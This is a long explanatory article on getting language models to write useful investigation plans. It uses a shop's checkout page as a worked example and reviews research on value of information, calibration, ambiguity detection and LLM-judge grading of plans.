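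REVOIR also treats a user's correction as information. If the user can easily say "no, I meant the other film", answering immediately may give the assistant as much information as asking. In tests on ambiguous factual questions with simulated users, REVOIR asked fewer questions when users could correct an answer, and needed fewer questions and corrections in total. Every other method compared in this way needed more of both. The same reasoning applies to investigations, where a plan is most valuable when a wrong decision is hard to reverse. If the shop can withdraw the page in a minute and restore it as quickly, withdrawing it for a few days and watching payments may be better than paying an analyst.

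On the factual questions, two methods that aimed to reduce uncertainty were about as accurate as REVOIR when the first answer was final, and one was slightly more accurate. But with GPT-5.4-mini they used 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions. Reducing uncertainty is a different goal from improving a decision. *Active Inference as Context Acquisition for AI Agents* (2026) proves that the two coincide if the task is to report probabilities and the report is scored with a standard logarithmic penalty. For a decision such as whether to withdraw a page, a check can reveal a lot about which customers left without improving the decision.

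The second test was to plan household cooking tasks for people with unstated preferences, such as non-dairy milk. With examples of other users' preferences in its prompt, REVOIR satisfied 56% to 59% of the preferences, compared with 44% for a model trained to ask clarifying questions, while asking roughly a fifth as many questions. It also beat a system that always asked by about six percentage points. These users were simulated too, and Nguyen-Hien and colleagues call tests with real people an important next step.

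Telling a model to reason longer did not have the same effect. When GPT-5.4-mini decided for itself whether to ask, it asked very little at any reasoning setting above "low", and its answers improved only slightly and unevenly. The researchers suggest that the model uses the extra reasoning to compose a better answer and gives little thought to whether more information would help. A developer who wants a model to weigh the benefit of an investigation against the effort probably has to build that comparison into the system or its instructions.

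### When the probabilities are wrong

Suppose the evidence supports a 60% chance that the page is to blame, but an overconfident model estimates 90%. The model would calculate that the analyst's check is worth nothing, because even a favourable verdict would leave the chance above 44% and the owner would still withdraw the page. The owner then withdraws it without a check that was actually worth £2,280. Overconfidence therefore makes a model less likely to propose the investigation that would reveal its error.

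*NeuronSifter* (2026), which describes an AI agent for prioritising treatments of the brain and nervous system, gives an upper limit on this error. When there are two possible answers, the error in a check's value is at most twice the largest possible loss multiplied by the error in the probability. In the shop, a probability that is wrong by ten percentage points could shift the value by up to £2,000. The actual error is usually smaller, but this limit is nearly as large as the value of the check. The limit also holds only if the model knows how reliable the check is. If the analyst is right only 70% of the time, the check is worth £440, which is less than the £1,000 fee.

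Correcting a model's confidence can help it decide whether to check. *Calibrate-Then-Act* (Ding, Tomlin and Durrett, 2026) tested Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on a game with a prize in one of three boxes. The model could check a box, which reduced the eventual prize, or commit to one. It followed the best possible strategy in 94% of games when it was given the probability of the prize being in each box, and in 23% when it wasn't. The comparison is lopsided, since a player who doesn't know the probabilities can match the best strategy only by luck. But it shows that even a small model can weigh what it loses by checking against the chance of being wrong if it has the probabilities.

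Getting the numbers is harder. On questions about obscure facts, the average gap between the model's stated confidence and its accuracy was about 62 percentage points. Ding and colleagues reduced the gap to about three points by fitting a correction on other questions with known answers. When the model used the corrected confidence to decide whether to search for documents, its score, which rewards accuracy and penalizes searching, rose only from 0.283 to 0.293. The correction also requires similar questions with known answers. A developer might have these for factual questions, but is unlikely to have them for whether one shop's checkout page is losing sales.

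A model can also state a reasonable probability and then make a decision that contradicts it. Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, asked six open models of 2 to 12 billion parameters for the probability of an event, such as a student dropping out. They then gave the models the cost of each kind of mistake and asked them to either act or hold back, with no option to investigate. When the models answered without working through the costs, each contradicted its stated probability in a quarter to a half of its decisions. The models also changed their probabilities once they were given the costs, although the evidence was the same. Step-by-step calculation reduced the contradictions to between 5% and 8% for three of the models, and training reduced them further in most cases. Larger models are probably more consistent, but having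 ordinary software do the arithmetic is still safer.

Yamin and colleagues also removed one or both costs from some problems and replaced them with irrelevant details, such as how long the intervention takes. Before training, and without step-by-step reasoning, the models correctly identified which cost was missing, or that none was, in only 11% to 43% of cases. Training raised this to at least 85%. Costs are often missing in practice too. The shop's owner never said what a lost sale or a withdrawn page would cost, and a model that assumes those figures without stating them may recommend the wrong check. A plan should state its assumed losses so that the owner can correct them.

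### When the real cause is not on the list

The formula covers only the explanations someone has thought of. A reader commenting on *Value of Information: Four Examples*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, points out that the method tends to assume a "small world", in which the model of the problem is complete and unbiased. The reader's example is choosing a career, where listing the options is probably harder than picking one.

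Suppose the shop's payment provider tightened its fraud filter in the same week, and the new filter wrongly rejects payments from one type of phone. An analyst who doesn't know this will see failures clustered on that phone and blame the page. If there is a 15% chance that the filter is the cause, and the analyst always blames the page in that case, the check is worth £1,200 instead of £2,280. That still just covers the £1,000 fee, but the owner might withdraw a good page and keep losing sales.

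Dong and colleagues avoided this problem by giving the model the full list of animals or diseases. REVOIR can add and drop interpretations as the conversation continues, which helps if a reply reveals something new. Nobody can assign an accurate probability to a cause they haven't thought of, but a plan can include "something else" as a rival answer, along with the results that would point to it. For example, if the old page now shows the same cluster of failures, something other than the new page is causing them. After a surprising result, the model should also revise its list of causes before it recalculates anything.

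### Checks that are useful only together

Dong and colleagues' method and REVOIR both estimate the value of a question as if the model would act immediately after the reply. This keeps the calculation manageable, but it can lead the model to reject an investigation that is worth doing.

In the shop example, with a 90% chance that the page is at fault, one favourable verdict from the analyst would reduce the chance to 50%. That is still above the 44% threshold for withdrawing the page, so the owner would withdraw it anyway. A single check is therefore worth nothing, and a model that plans only one step ahead would never order it. But if a second analyst, whose mistakes are independent of the first's, also cleared the page, the chance would fall to 10% and the owner should keep it. Together, the two checks are worth about £560. The owner needs the second only if the first is favourable, which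 happens 18% of the time. At £100 per check, the expected cost is £118, so the pair is worth buying.

Looking further ahead solves this, but the number of possible sequences grows quickly. *NeuronSifter* limits the number of steps. *ActiveEvidence* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) takes another approach for an agent that pays to look at images. The agent estimates how much more or less two images are worth together than separately, and calculates these combined effects only where they could still change its next action. On average, it calculated about 20 effects per decision instead of 191, and it chose the same action as the full calculation 99% of the time. Matching the full calculation doesn't guarantee a good choice, because both rely on the agent's own estimates, which can be wrong.

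For most written plans, it may be enough for the model to calculate the value of the whole plan as well as that of each step. It can then keep a step that has no value alone but makes a later step useful.

### When someone else pays

A cost can be subtracted from a benefit only if both are in the same unit, according to a Linköping University lecture on sampling. In a plan, this may mean putting a price on an employee's afternoon or a customer's patience, but deciding whose costs to count is harder.

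Suppose the check costs the owner £200 and requires unpaid work from the page's designer, who values that time at £2,500. The owner gains £2,280 and pays only £200, but the total cost is £2,700, so the check isn't worth doing. Howard's measure, the most the decision-maker should pay, misses this because it includes only what the information is worth to the owner. Dong and colleagues charge the same amount for every question, and REVOIR counts the user's effort in reading and writing. Neither includes the cost to people outside the conversation. The problem is smaller in Pauker and Kassirer's theory because the patient who bears the risk of the test is usually the one who benefits from it.

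Information can also do harm when several people are involved, even if collecting it is free. A person deciding alone can always ignore a free observation, so its value is never negative. *Seen Is Set in Stone* (2026) contrasts this with a result by the economist Jack Hirshleifer, who showed in 1971 that traders can be worse off if someone announces an outcome before they trade. For example, two farmers who don't know whose crop will fail can agree to share the loss. If they both learn whose it will be from a forecast before they sign, the lucky farmer has no reason to agree, and the other loses the protection. Sending the results of an investigation to several people can have the same effect, and a calculation based only on the asker's decision leaves out that harm.

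## Getting a model to write a usable plan

A developer can use a prompt alone to get a model to write down the possible answers, their probabilities and the consequences of being wrong, and then build a plan on them. The model should give the rival answers and a provisional answer first, because a step can only be chosen to distinguish between answers that are already listed. It should then find the step that would distinguish between them with the least effort, explain what each result would mean, and specify when to stop.

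The prompt below follows that order. No one has tested it as a whole, though experiments support some of its parts.

> If you can answer the question reliably with what you have, do so. Otherwise, write an investigation plan of under 450 words. First say how you understand the question, which decision depends on it and which fact is missing. If the user already knows that fact, ask for it and stop. List the answers that could be true, including "something else" and a dull one, such as chance or a recording error, and give each a probability. Say what the user should do now if no further work is possible, and state any costs or losses you have assumed. Then list possible checks, with the result you would expect from each check under each answer. Drop any check that could not change the user's decision. Also drop any that would give the same result under every answer, unless a later check depends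 on it. If you can do a remaining check yourself, quickly and within the access you have, do it now, but do not spend money, change anything or contact anyone without permission. Then update the probabilities and go back to listing possible checks. If the answer is now clear enough, give it and leave out the plan. Otherwise, put the remaining checks in order, cheapest first, and leave out the ones you dropped. For each, say who does it, which records or people to consult, how long it takes, what it costs and what to do after each possible result, including an unclear one. Finally, say when to stop.

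The opening line guards against plans for questions the model could have answered. Ling and colleagues' results with the "Unknown" option suggest that this is a risk. Naming the missing fact early should make a model more likely to act on it, as a similar instruction did in *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap*. The instruction to predict results resembles the prompts in *ULTRADISCOVERY*.

### A full plan for the shop

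Suppose the model has no access to the shop's accounts. A good reply to the owner's question about the 8% drop would look something like this:

> I take your question to be whether the new checkout page is losing sales and should be withdrawn. I can't tell yet, because the page and the tracking tool changed in the same week.
>
> I'd put the chance that the new tool is missing orders at 50%, that the page is losing sales at 30%, and that it was a slow week or something else at 20%. I'd keep the page for now. I'm assuming that a bad page would cost you £10,000 over six months and that withdrawing a good one would cost £8,000. Please correct those figures if they're wrong.
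>
> 1. You could start by comparing tracked sales with payment records (half an hour, free). The tool shows 500 orders in the week before the change and 460 in the week after. You'd count completed payments in your payment provider's account for the same two weeks, by the date the customer paid.
>    - If there are still about 500 after the change, the tool is missing orders. I'd keep the page, have the tool fixed and stop.
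>    - If there are about 460, the loss is real, and the chance that the page is to blame rises to 60%. I'd suggest doing the next check today, or putting the old page back until you can.
>    - If the number is in between, I'd have the tool fixed and count payments again next week. The rest of the drop could easily be chance.
> 2. You could then look for new payment failures by listing failed payments for both weeks by phone and browser (one hour, the price of two test orders).
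>    - If failures jumped on one device, I'd place a test order on that device through each page. If only the new page fails, I'd withdraw it until someone repairs it. If both fail, I'd keep it and ask the payment provider what changed. If neither fails, I'd go on to step 3.
>    - If there was no jump, the page may still be confusing people who leave before paying. I'm guessing that half of page faults wouldn't show up in this check, so the chance that the page is to blame falls only to about 43%. I'd go on to step 3.
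> 3. A web analyst could find out where customers leave the page (£1,000, about a week, needs your approval). I'd withdraw the page if the analyst blames it, and keep it otherwise. I'd stop there, because another check would probably cost more than it saved.
>
> If you'd rather not pay for an analyst, you could count payments for two more weeks. If they return to about 500 a week, I'd keep the page. If they stay low, I'd put the old page back and see whether sales recover.

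The later probabilities follow from the first ones. If payments fell along with tracked orders, the tool is no longer a good explanation. That leaves 30% for the page and 20% for everything else, so the page's probability becomes 60%. If half of page faults would not show up in the list of failed payments, an unchanged list halves the page's weight from 60 to 30, against 40 for everything else. The page's probability is then 43%, close to the point where the analyst's check is worth most.

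These numbers are guesses, and a different model might start with 40% for the page. The plan would hardly change, because the payment comparison is so easy and informative that it comes first under almost any reasonable starting estimate. The assumed losses matter more. If the owner replied that withdrawing the page would cost almost nothing, the best advice would be to restore the old page immediately and investigate later.

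### What the model should do itself

If the model has permission to read the payment account, it should count the payments itself instead of sending the owner that plan. If it finds about 500, it should tell the owner that the new tool is missing roughly 40 orders a week, and that the page can stay but the tool needs fixing.

If payments did fall, the model can also list the failures by device. It needs the owner only after that, because a test order spends money, putting the old page back changes the live shop, and the analyst charges a fee. Counting payments for another two weeks takes only time. An agent that can schedule its own work could offer to do the count, but the owner still has to decide which page to use in the meantime.

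Having access to a record doesn't mean the model may use it for any purpose. The list of failed payments may include customers' names and addresses. The owner probably granted access expecting the model to read the list and count failures, but sending it to an outside analyst is a separate decision. The model could propose sending the analyst a version without names.

Coding and research agents already separate planning from acting to some extent. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, has a plan mode in which it reads files and proposes changes but edits nothing until the user approves. At its launch in December 2024, Google's Deep Research agent showed users a research plan to revise or approve before it started searching. These features give users control over what the agent does next. But they produce plans for completing a task, and such a plan can be good without listing rival answers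 or explaining what a surprising result would mean. A user who wants an investigation plan still has to ask for those parts.

### What developers ask of their models

OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company wants its GPT models to behave. The October 2025 version (OpenAI, 2025) addressed acting on a misunderstood request, with the example of a user who asks for help cleaning up a desktop and loses all the files on it. To avoid this, the model was supposed to consider which actions depended on assumptions about the user's goals and to ask clarifying questions "as appropriate". The latest revision, in August 2026, added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits" and clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026).

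The current version of OpenAI's Model Spec dates from 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models now take more consequential actions and need good judgment in situations their instructions don't address. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that one of the Spec's five values is honesty and transparency, which includes being truthful about the model's uncertainty. Another is to strengthen people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

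The blogger Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* that GPT should cover the possible meanings of an ambiguous question if it can, and otherwise ask for clarification as needed or offer a safer alternative. It should also check with users who might not endorse their request on reflection. OpenAI wants the model to state its assumption or ask when context leaves something unclear, or when an action is sensitive or expensive. Cornelißen (2026), in *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern*, a German article on the revision, gives the Spec's example of an agent that pays invoices automatically but asks first if the bank details have changed.

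The Spec therefore allows a model to carry on without the user when a task is routine. Unless explicitly told otherwise, the model must treat the side effects of its actions as real, even if the task looks like a simulation or a test. OpenAI also moved the rule on controlling and communicating side effects to a level that users can override, so the shop's owner could presumably tell an agent to place test orders and switch pages as it sees fit.

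Mowshowitz argues that many of the new examples have answers too obvious to teach anything about difficult cases. The invoice example seems to have this problem, since changed bank details are a familiar sign of fraud. A harder case is a £5 test order that would probably settle the owner's question. The owner would almost certainly approve, but the model would be spending someone else's money. The prompt above is cautious and requires permission, so the model will occasionally ask an unnecessary question.

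Anthropic published its constitution for Claude in January 2026. Mowshowitz contrasts its emphasis on character and virtue with the Model Spec's principles and rules of action, but the two documents are fairly close on the points that matter for plans. Anthropic wants Claude to be open about how confident it is. Because stopping a long task to wait for a person can waste a lot of time, Anthropic asks Claude to find a way to put the question to someone, or to make clear and reversible choices, and to keep working in the meantime. It wants more caution before destructive actions, when pausing to confirm is most likely to be worth the delay.

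Neither document appears to ask for investigation plans. Both support some parts of one, such as admitting uncertainty, stating assumptions and leaving important decisions to the user. But a model could follow this guidance by replying "I'm not sure whether the page is to blame. Would you like to withdraw it?" That reply is honest and leaves the choice to the owner, but it offers no way to find out whether the page is to blame. Even clear guidance would not guarantee plans, since Cornelißen notes that OpenAI acknowledges its deployed models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec". For now, a developer who wants plans has to request them in the prompt or train a model to write them.

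### Steps that fit every answer

A model can follow the format of the prompt and still write a bad plan. The easiest fault to spot is a step that doesn't discriminate. Writing out the expected results exposes it:

| Check | If the tool is missing orders | If the page is losing sales | If it was one slow week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey customers who bought something | Mostly satisfied | Mostly satisfied | Mostly satisfied |
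| Watch the tracking tool for another week | Stays near 460 | Stays near 460 | Returns to about 500 |
| Compare tracked orders with payments | More payments than tracked orders | The two match | The two match |
| List failed payments by device | No change | May jump on one device | No change |

The survey is useless here because it doesn't include the customers who gave up on the page. No single check in the table separates all three, so the plan needs more than one step.

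A model can also fill in such a table badly. It might write that buyers would complain if the page were at fault, which would make the survey look like a good step. The table doesn't prevent this, but it lets the owner see the claim and object to it.

### Settling on one explanation too early

A subtler fault is a plan in which every step gathers evidence for the same answer. If the model's first explanation is the checkout page, it may suggest testing how quickly the page loads, reading customer complaints and asking a designer to review the buttons. Each step will probably turn something up, because most web pages have flaws, but none of them checks the tracking tool.

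BBQ-Bench, a test by Wu, Zhang and Zhang, shows how this happens when a model chooses its own experiments. Each of the 20 tasks hides a rule, such as whether a number is prime. The model picks inputs, sees the outputs and writes notes of up to 300 words on its observations, hypotheses and next experiments. It solves the task if it then correctly predicts the output for every test input. Ten models, the newest from late 2025, and 12 first-year MIT students attempted the tasks. Gemini 3 Pro did best, solving 92.5% of the tasks, and many of the models beat the students.

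The failures are more useful here than the scores. One hidden rule moves the alphabetically earliest letter in a string forward one place, the second-earliest forward two places, and so on. GPT-4.1 kept submitting strings that were already in alphabetical order and concluded that the shift depended on a letter's position in the string. Both rules turn "abc" into "bdf", so that result fits either one. For "cab", the true rule gives "fbd" and the model's rule gives "dce". GPT-4.1 didn't try an unsorted string until its nineteenth query, and then missed that the result contradicted its rule.

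GPT-5.1, a much stronger model, made a similar mistake. It decided early that only the pattern of repeated letters mattered, so it submitted strings full of a's and b's. After 100 queries, its leading observation was about whether a string contained "ab", which had nothing to do with the rule.

Deleting the notes didn't solve the problem. With its notes, GPT-4.1 found the letter-shifting rule in four of ten runs of up to 20 queries. Without them, it found the rule in only one of ten runs of up to 50 queries, and that time it guessed the rule from the initial examples. Wu and colleagues conclude that the extra data itself misled the model. There were too few runs to establish this, but it is plausible because the model still had the old queries and results, and nearly all of them fitted the wrong rule.

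The team read the transcripts and found that models did better when they kept a wide range of hypotheses for longer. This supports asking for rival answers first, though nobody tested whether that instruction would have helped. The tasks are easier than most investigations in that queries carry no penalty and the rule always gives the same output for the same input. A shop owner who follows the wrong explanation may lose weeks of sales before seeing evidence against it.

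The prompt partly guards against this by requiring the model to predict results. If the page is the most likely cause, at least one early check should have a possible result that would rule it out. In the shop plan, the payment comparison is that check. A developer could add a line asking the model which result would make it abandon its leading answer, and have it do that check first.

### Steps too vague to carry out

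Two competent people could follow the instruction "Compare tracked sales with payment records" differently. One might count payments by the date the customer paid, and the other by the date the money reached the shop's bank account. Suppose sales really did fall to 460 and the money takes three days to arrive. The bank's figures for that week would then include three days of orders from before the change, so they would show about 477 payments. The owner would wrongly conclude that the new tool had missed 17 orders. The plan therefore specifies the date the customer paid.

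*IdeaAmbig* (Ma, Zhao and colleagues, September 2026) tested whether models notice this kind of gap in descriptions of research methods. It defines a description as ready when a competent person could build the method from it without unsupported assumptions about its core. A description isn't ready if two competent people could make materially different choices and nothing shows which one the author intended. In one case, an ambiguous definition of "activated parameters" left the size of a comparison model undetermined.

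The benchmark has 660 cases with one important gap each. In 163 of them, the gap had caused trouble for people, who reported it in public code repositories or in attempts to reproduce a paper. The researchers created each of the other 497 by changing one detail in a complete description. They gave 13 models three tasks: judging whether a description was ready, locating the gap, and writing an action that would fill it. The action could be a question for the author or an instruction to inspect something, such as the code or an experiment log.

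Finding the gap was the hardest part. The best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored only 9.6% on the real cases, but this understates its ability because the measure also required it to put each gap in the right category and subcategory. When Ma and colleagues asked only for a description of the gap, the model found the right one 40.5% of the time. When they also asked for categories, it described the right gap in 16.0% of cases. The extra labelling seems to have made the model worse at the main task, which is a reason to keep a planning prompt short. The seven instructions above may already have some of this effect.

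GPT-5.6 Sol wrote a successful action 80.6% of the time when the researchers told it what was missing, compared with 13.6% when it had to find the gap itself. Most of the remaining failures were actions that requested too little information. Carrying out the actions was harder than writing them. In a small follow-up on 20 selected cases, a model that knew what was missing searched the papers' materials and found a supported answer in a quarter of the cases.

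A vague description can still produce something that appears to work. The researchers had GPT-5.6 Sol write code for 20 method components whose descriptions lacked a detail. The code ran in 70% of cases but implemented the intended detail in only 30%. Supplying the missing detail raised those figures to 95% and 90%. Similarly, the owner who counts payments by the wrong date gets a plausible number and no error message.

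These results apply to plans only indirectly. Most of the cases come from machine learning, and a method description is longer and more technical than a plan step like "count completed payments". But each case had exactly one target gap, while a careless plan may have several.

The results suggest that a model shouldn't be the only judge of its own plan. GPT-5.6 Sol accepted 31% of the incomplete real descriptions and rejected 34% of the complete ones. When it proposed more candidate gaps, the right one was more likely to be on its list, but it was no better at picking it out. A person who knows the shop's systems might do better with the same list. Another easy safeguard is to give each step, without the rest of the conversation, to two people or two separate runs of a model and ask exactly what they would do. If one would count by payment date and the other by bank date, the step needs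 another sentence specifying which date to use.

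## Grading a plan

Every step in a plan can be clear enough to carry out, and the plan can still waste the owner's time. To find out how good the whole plan is, an expert can read it, an LLM judge can mark it against a rubric, or someone can do the work and see where it leads. For the shop, the three methods compare roughly like this:

| Method | What it measures | What it costs | What it misses |
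|---|---|---|---|
| Expert reading | Whether the plan looks sound to someone who knows online shops | Perhaps half an hour of a web analyst's time | Faults that appear only when the work starts, such as a payment provider that doesn't record customers' devices |
| Rubric with an LLM judge | Whether the plan has the features on a list | A few pence per plan, once someone has written the rubric | Good ideas that aren't on the list, and false statements that sound right |
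| Carrying the plan out | Whether the owner reaches the right decision, and at what cost | Anything from half an hour to £1,000 and a week | Whether the result was luck, and how another plan would have done |

The two cheaper methods are worth using only if their scores predict what happens when someone does the work.

### An example rubric

The rubric below is an illustration. Nobody has tested whether plans that score well on it lead to better decisions.

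1. **No direct answer was available.** If the model could have answered reliably, or looked the answer up itself, the plan scores 0 and marking stops.
2. **Correct gap.** The plan names the missing fact on which the user's decision depends.
3. **Discriminating steps.** The possible results of the steps would favour different answers.
4. **Interpretation fixed in advance.** The plan says what each possible result would mean and what the user should do about it.
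5. **Cost in proportion.** Cheap, informative steps come first, and no step costs more than it is likely to be worth.

A plan that passes the first test earns 0, 1 or 2 points on each of the other criteria, so the highest score is 8.

Take the first, shorter plan for the shop, which starts with the payment provider's records. Now suppose another model sends the owner this longer reply:

> An 8% drop can have many causes, so I recommend investigating in four phases before you make any decision. The first (days 1–5) is to review the tracking tool's dashboard, including visits, orders and revenue per visitor, compare the figures with those from before the launch, and note any trends. The second (days 6–15) is to ask recent buyers what they liked about the new checkout page, what confused them and what they would improve. The third (days 10–20) is to have a design specialist review the page's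 layout, loading speed and wording, and compare the page with those of leading competitors. The fourth (weeks 4–14) is to run a controlled experiment, showing half your customers the old page and half the new one, and test the results for statistical significance. Seasonal demand, marketing, pricing and the change of tracking tool may all play a part. I also recommend documenting your findings and sharing them with everyone involved. I can draft the survey questions or a detailed timeline.

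| Criterion | Short plan | Long plan |
|---|---|---|
| No direct answer was available | Pass | Pass |
| Correct gap | 2. It asks whether the page is losing sales | 1. It mentions the new tool but treats the drop as real |
| Discriminating steps | 2. Payment records separate a faulty tool from a real loss | 1. Only the experiment could separate the answers |
| Interpretation fixed in advance | 1. It doesn't say how to read the payments after two more weeks | 0. No result leads to any particular action |
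| Cost in proportion | 2. The first step takes half an hour | 0. The useful step starts in week 4 and takes ten weeks |
| Total | 7 out of 8 | 2 out of 8 |

Even the experiment only just deserves its point. If the owner counts orders with the new tracking tool, and the tool fails mainly on the new page, a working page will appear to be losing orders.

The long plan has dates, phases and a respectable method, and an LLM judge without a rubric might well prefer it. The rubric helps because it doesn't reward length. But a model could easily add a line such as "If buyers report confusion, the page is at fault", and a careless judge would give it a point for interpretation, although some buyers will report confusion about almost any page. To apply the first criterion, the judge also needs to know which records the model could open, which the plan alone doesn't show.

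### Marking with a language model

Huang, Cucerzan and colleagues (2025) tested this kind of marking on research plans in *Idea2Plan*. They used papers that the machine learning conference ICML had selected for special presentation in 2025. They left out papers that were public before October 2024, when GPT-5's training data ends, so that the tested models would not have seen the research. A language model extracted a short statement of the idea and the plan followed in each paper, then turned the plan into yes-or-no questions. The test set has 200 papers.

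The tested model sees only the idea. It writes a plan covering the introduction, key literature, methods, experiments, and resources and ethics. The plan's score is the share of questions answered "yes", averaged over those five parts. One paper was about whether jailbreaks, which are ways of getting around a model's safety training, make the model's answers less useful. Two of the questions were whether the plan would train a model on pairs of prompts and refusals, and whether it would analyse how the loss of usefulness varied with task difficulty. GPT-5's plan included only the training.

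With a minimal prompt, GPT-5 scored 62.0%, GPT-5-mini 56.7%, o4-mini 45.7%, GPT-4.1 34.9% and the small open model Phi-4 19.3%. All of these models are now old. GPT-5 scored 71% on methods but only 48% on literature. Letting it search for papers barely changed its overall score, which was 61.9%.

Huang and colleagues checked the judges by marking ten plans by hand, two for each of five papers. The best judge, o4-mini, matched the human marks on 91% of the questions, compared with about half for guessing. Its F1 score, which accounts for both wrongly awarded and wrongly withheld points, was 0.91. It cost 16 cents per plan, while GPT-4.1-mini matched 89% of the human marks for half a cent. These are good results, but ten plans is a small sample.

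A judge can accurately apply a rubric that measures the wrong thing. Each rubric comes from one published paper, so a plan scores well if it resembles what those researchers eventually did. Huang and colleagues tried to limit this by basing the questions on broad choices that any reasonable plan should address. Eight researchers each checked the rubric for one paper, and their average rating for every part was at least 4 out of 5. However, Li and Chen (2026) point out in *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* that the idea in a published paper is rarely the one the project began with. A rubric taken from the finished paper may therefore include choices that the researchers made only after an early experiment failed.

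A plan also doesn't lose points for useless steps. When Huang and colleagues let GPT-4.1 and o4-mini write longer plans, the models' scores rose. The extra material may have been good, but under this kind of grading, scores would also have risen if the models had simply mentioned more things. A rubric for investigation plans needs a way to deduct points for useless steps, because each extra step takes the user time or effort.

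The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, got a less encouraging result. In *Long-Form Tasks*, Pencharz, Flesch and Sandbrink asked models from late 2024 for step-by-step laboratory instructions, including how to genetically engineer a petunia. Experts wrote a rubric with scores from 0 to 10, where each score required everything needed for the scores below it. A plan that scored 5 or more counted as feasible. An LLM judge marked each plan ten times, and by its median score 86% of the plans from OpenAI's o1-preview were feasible. Human experts then used the same rubric to re-mark a small sample of the plans that the judge had called feasible, and downgraded more than 70% of them. A common reason was that the judge had accepted a generic vector, the DNA that carries the new gene into the plant, when the rubric required the plan to name a specific one.

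The two results conflict less than they seem to. The experts re-marked only plans that had passed, so they could find plans the judge had wrongly passed, but not plans it had wrongly failed. The scoring rule also matters, because a single mistake can change the result when a plan must meet every criterion, but has little effect on an average over many questions. A judge that is right on 91% of separate questions would mark ten in a row correctly only 39% of the time, if its mistakes are independent.

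Pencharz and colleagues also found that their judge gave low scores to valid approaches missing from the rubric. The judge sometimes credited plans with information they didn't contain, and it couldn't check facts. Experts had to revise the rubric several times, and little of that work carried over to the next task, so grading costs more than the few cents per plan. A general rubric like the one for the shop avoids writing new criteria each time, but then the judge has to rely on its own knowledge of what a payment record can show.

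### Scores before and after the work

Human experts also misjudge plans. *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) compared the scores of research ideas before and after someone carried them out. The ideas came from an earlier study in which experts rated written proposals from human researchers and from a system based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an older model. Each proposal was for a new way of prompting language models and was meant to take at most three months.

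In the second study, 43 researchers each received a random idea on a topic they had chosen. People had written 19 of the ideas and the AI system 24, and the researchers didn't know which kind they had. They spent an average of 103 hours on the work and produced code and a short paper. They could change details of the experiments but not the proposed method. Then 58 reviewers, who also didn't know where the ideas came from, wrote 181 reviews. The average scores, out of 10, were:

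| Measure | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

Before the work was done, reviewers rated effectiveness by how well they expected the method to perform, and AI ideas led by 6.00 to 4.83. Once the results were in, AI ideas trailed by 4.13 to 4.78.

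That later difference is not statistically significant when each idea counts once. With only 43 ideas, and wide variation within each group, a few unusually good or bad projects could produce a gap of 0.66 points. Judging by the reported p-value of 0.27, the gap would have needed to be about one point to be significant. Treating every review as a separate data point makes the difference significant, with a p-value of 0.01, but multiple reviews of the same project are not independent evidence about AI ideas. That analysis also tested only whether AI ideas scored lower, which makes significance easier to reach. So the study doesn't establish that the human ideas were better.

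Si and colleagues did establish that readers overrated the AI ideas more than the human ideas. They compared each idea's score after the work with its score before, which removes most of the variation between ideas. AI ideas lost an average of 1.88 points on effectiveness, while human ideas lost 0.05. A difference that large would rarely arise by chance (p = 0.003).

Reading the proposals was also little help in picking out the best ideas within each group. The correlation between effectiveness scores for the proposals and for the resulting papers was 0.17 for AI ideas and 0.02 for human ideas, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none. The correlation for excitement about AI ideas was −0.32, so the more exciting proposals tended to become the less exciting papers. With so few ideas, these figures are imprecise, and a modest positive correlation remains possible. Still, a developer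 who generates 20 plans and keeps the one that reads best may mostly be selecting for good writing.

Judging by the reviews, the scores probably changed because readers of the proposals often assumed that the experiments would succeed, while reviewers of the finished work could see the results. Those reviewers noticed missing comparisons, unsuitable measures and heavy computing requirements that almost nobody had mentioned at the proposal stage. Some faults appeared only when a researcher tried to start the work. One AI proposal relied on a set of ethical dilemmas that didn't exist, and another called for two datasets that lacked the information it needed. Six AI proposals called for people to evaluate the outputs, but the researchers used automatic evaluation instead to save time and money. No human proposal needed that change. Leaving out those six ideas didn't alter the main result.

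Investigation plans can have the same faults. A plan that tells the owner to list failed payments by device reads well even if the payment provider doesn't record devices. But part of the drop in the AI scores doesn't apply to investigation plans. A research idea disappoints if its method doesn't work, whereas an investigation that rules out the checkout page as the cause has succeeded. The AI ideas also came from one old model and concerned only prompting, so we can't infer much about current models from the size of the drop. The safest conclusion is that a high score based only on reading a plan is weak evidence that the plan will work.

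The obvious difficulty is cost. Si and colleagues paid $20 an hour plus a $600 bonus, which came to about $2,700 for an average project before computing costs. A review of a finished project cost $50 and took 52 minutes on average.

LLM judges have trouble with unexecuted ideas too. Li and Chen took early versions of 26 research ideas and gave an LLM judge two possible next versions of each. One was the version the researchers had carried out, with the results removed, and the other was an untested rewrite by a language model. Overall, the judge preferred the researchers' version in 13 pairs and the rewrite in 10, and its preference changed with the order of presentation in the other three. It favoured the researchers' versions on novelty and excitement but leaned towards the rewrites on feasibility and effectiveness, which only doing the work can confirm. Letting the judge search the literature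 didn't solve the problem. It found similar work for the researchers' specific claims, while several of the rewrites' claims were too general to match anything. Nobody carried out the rewrites, so some of them may have been better.

### Grading by outcome and cost

Grading by results is easier in medicine, because hospitals have many past cases with a known diagnosis. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark built at Microsoft from 304 difficult cases published in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. A model or a doctor starts with two or three sentences about the patient, then can ask questions, order tests or commit to a diagnosis, which ends the case.

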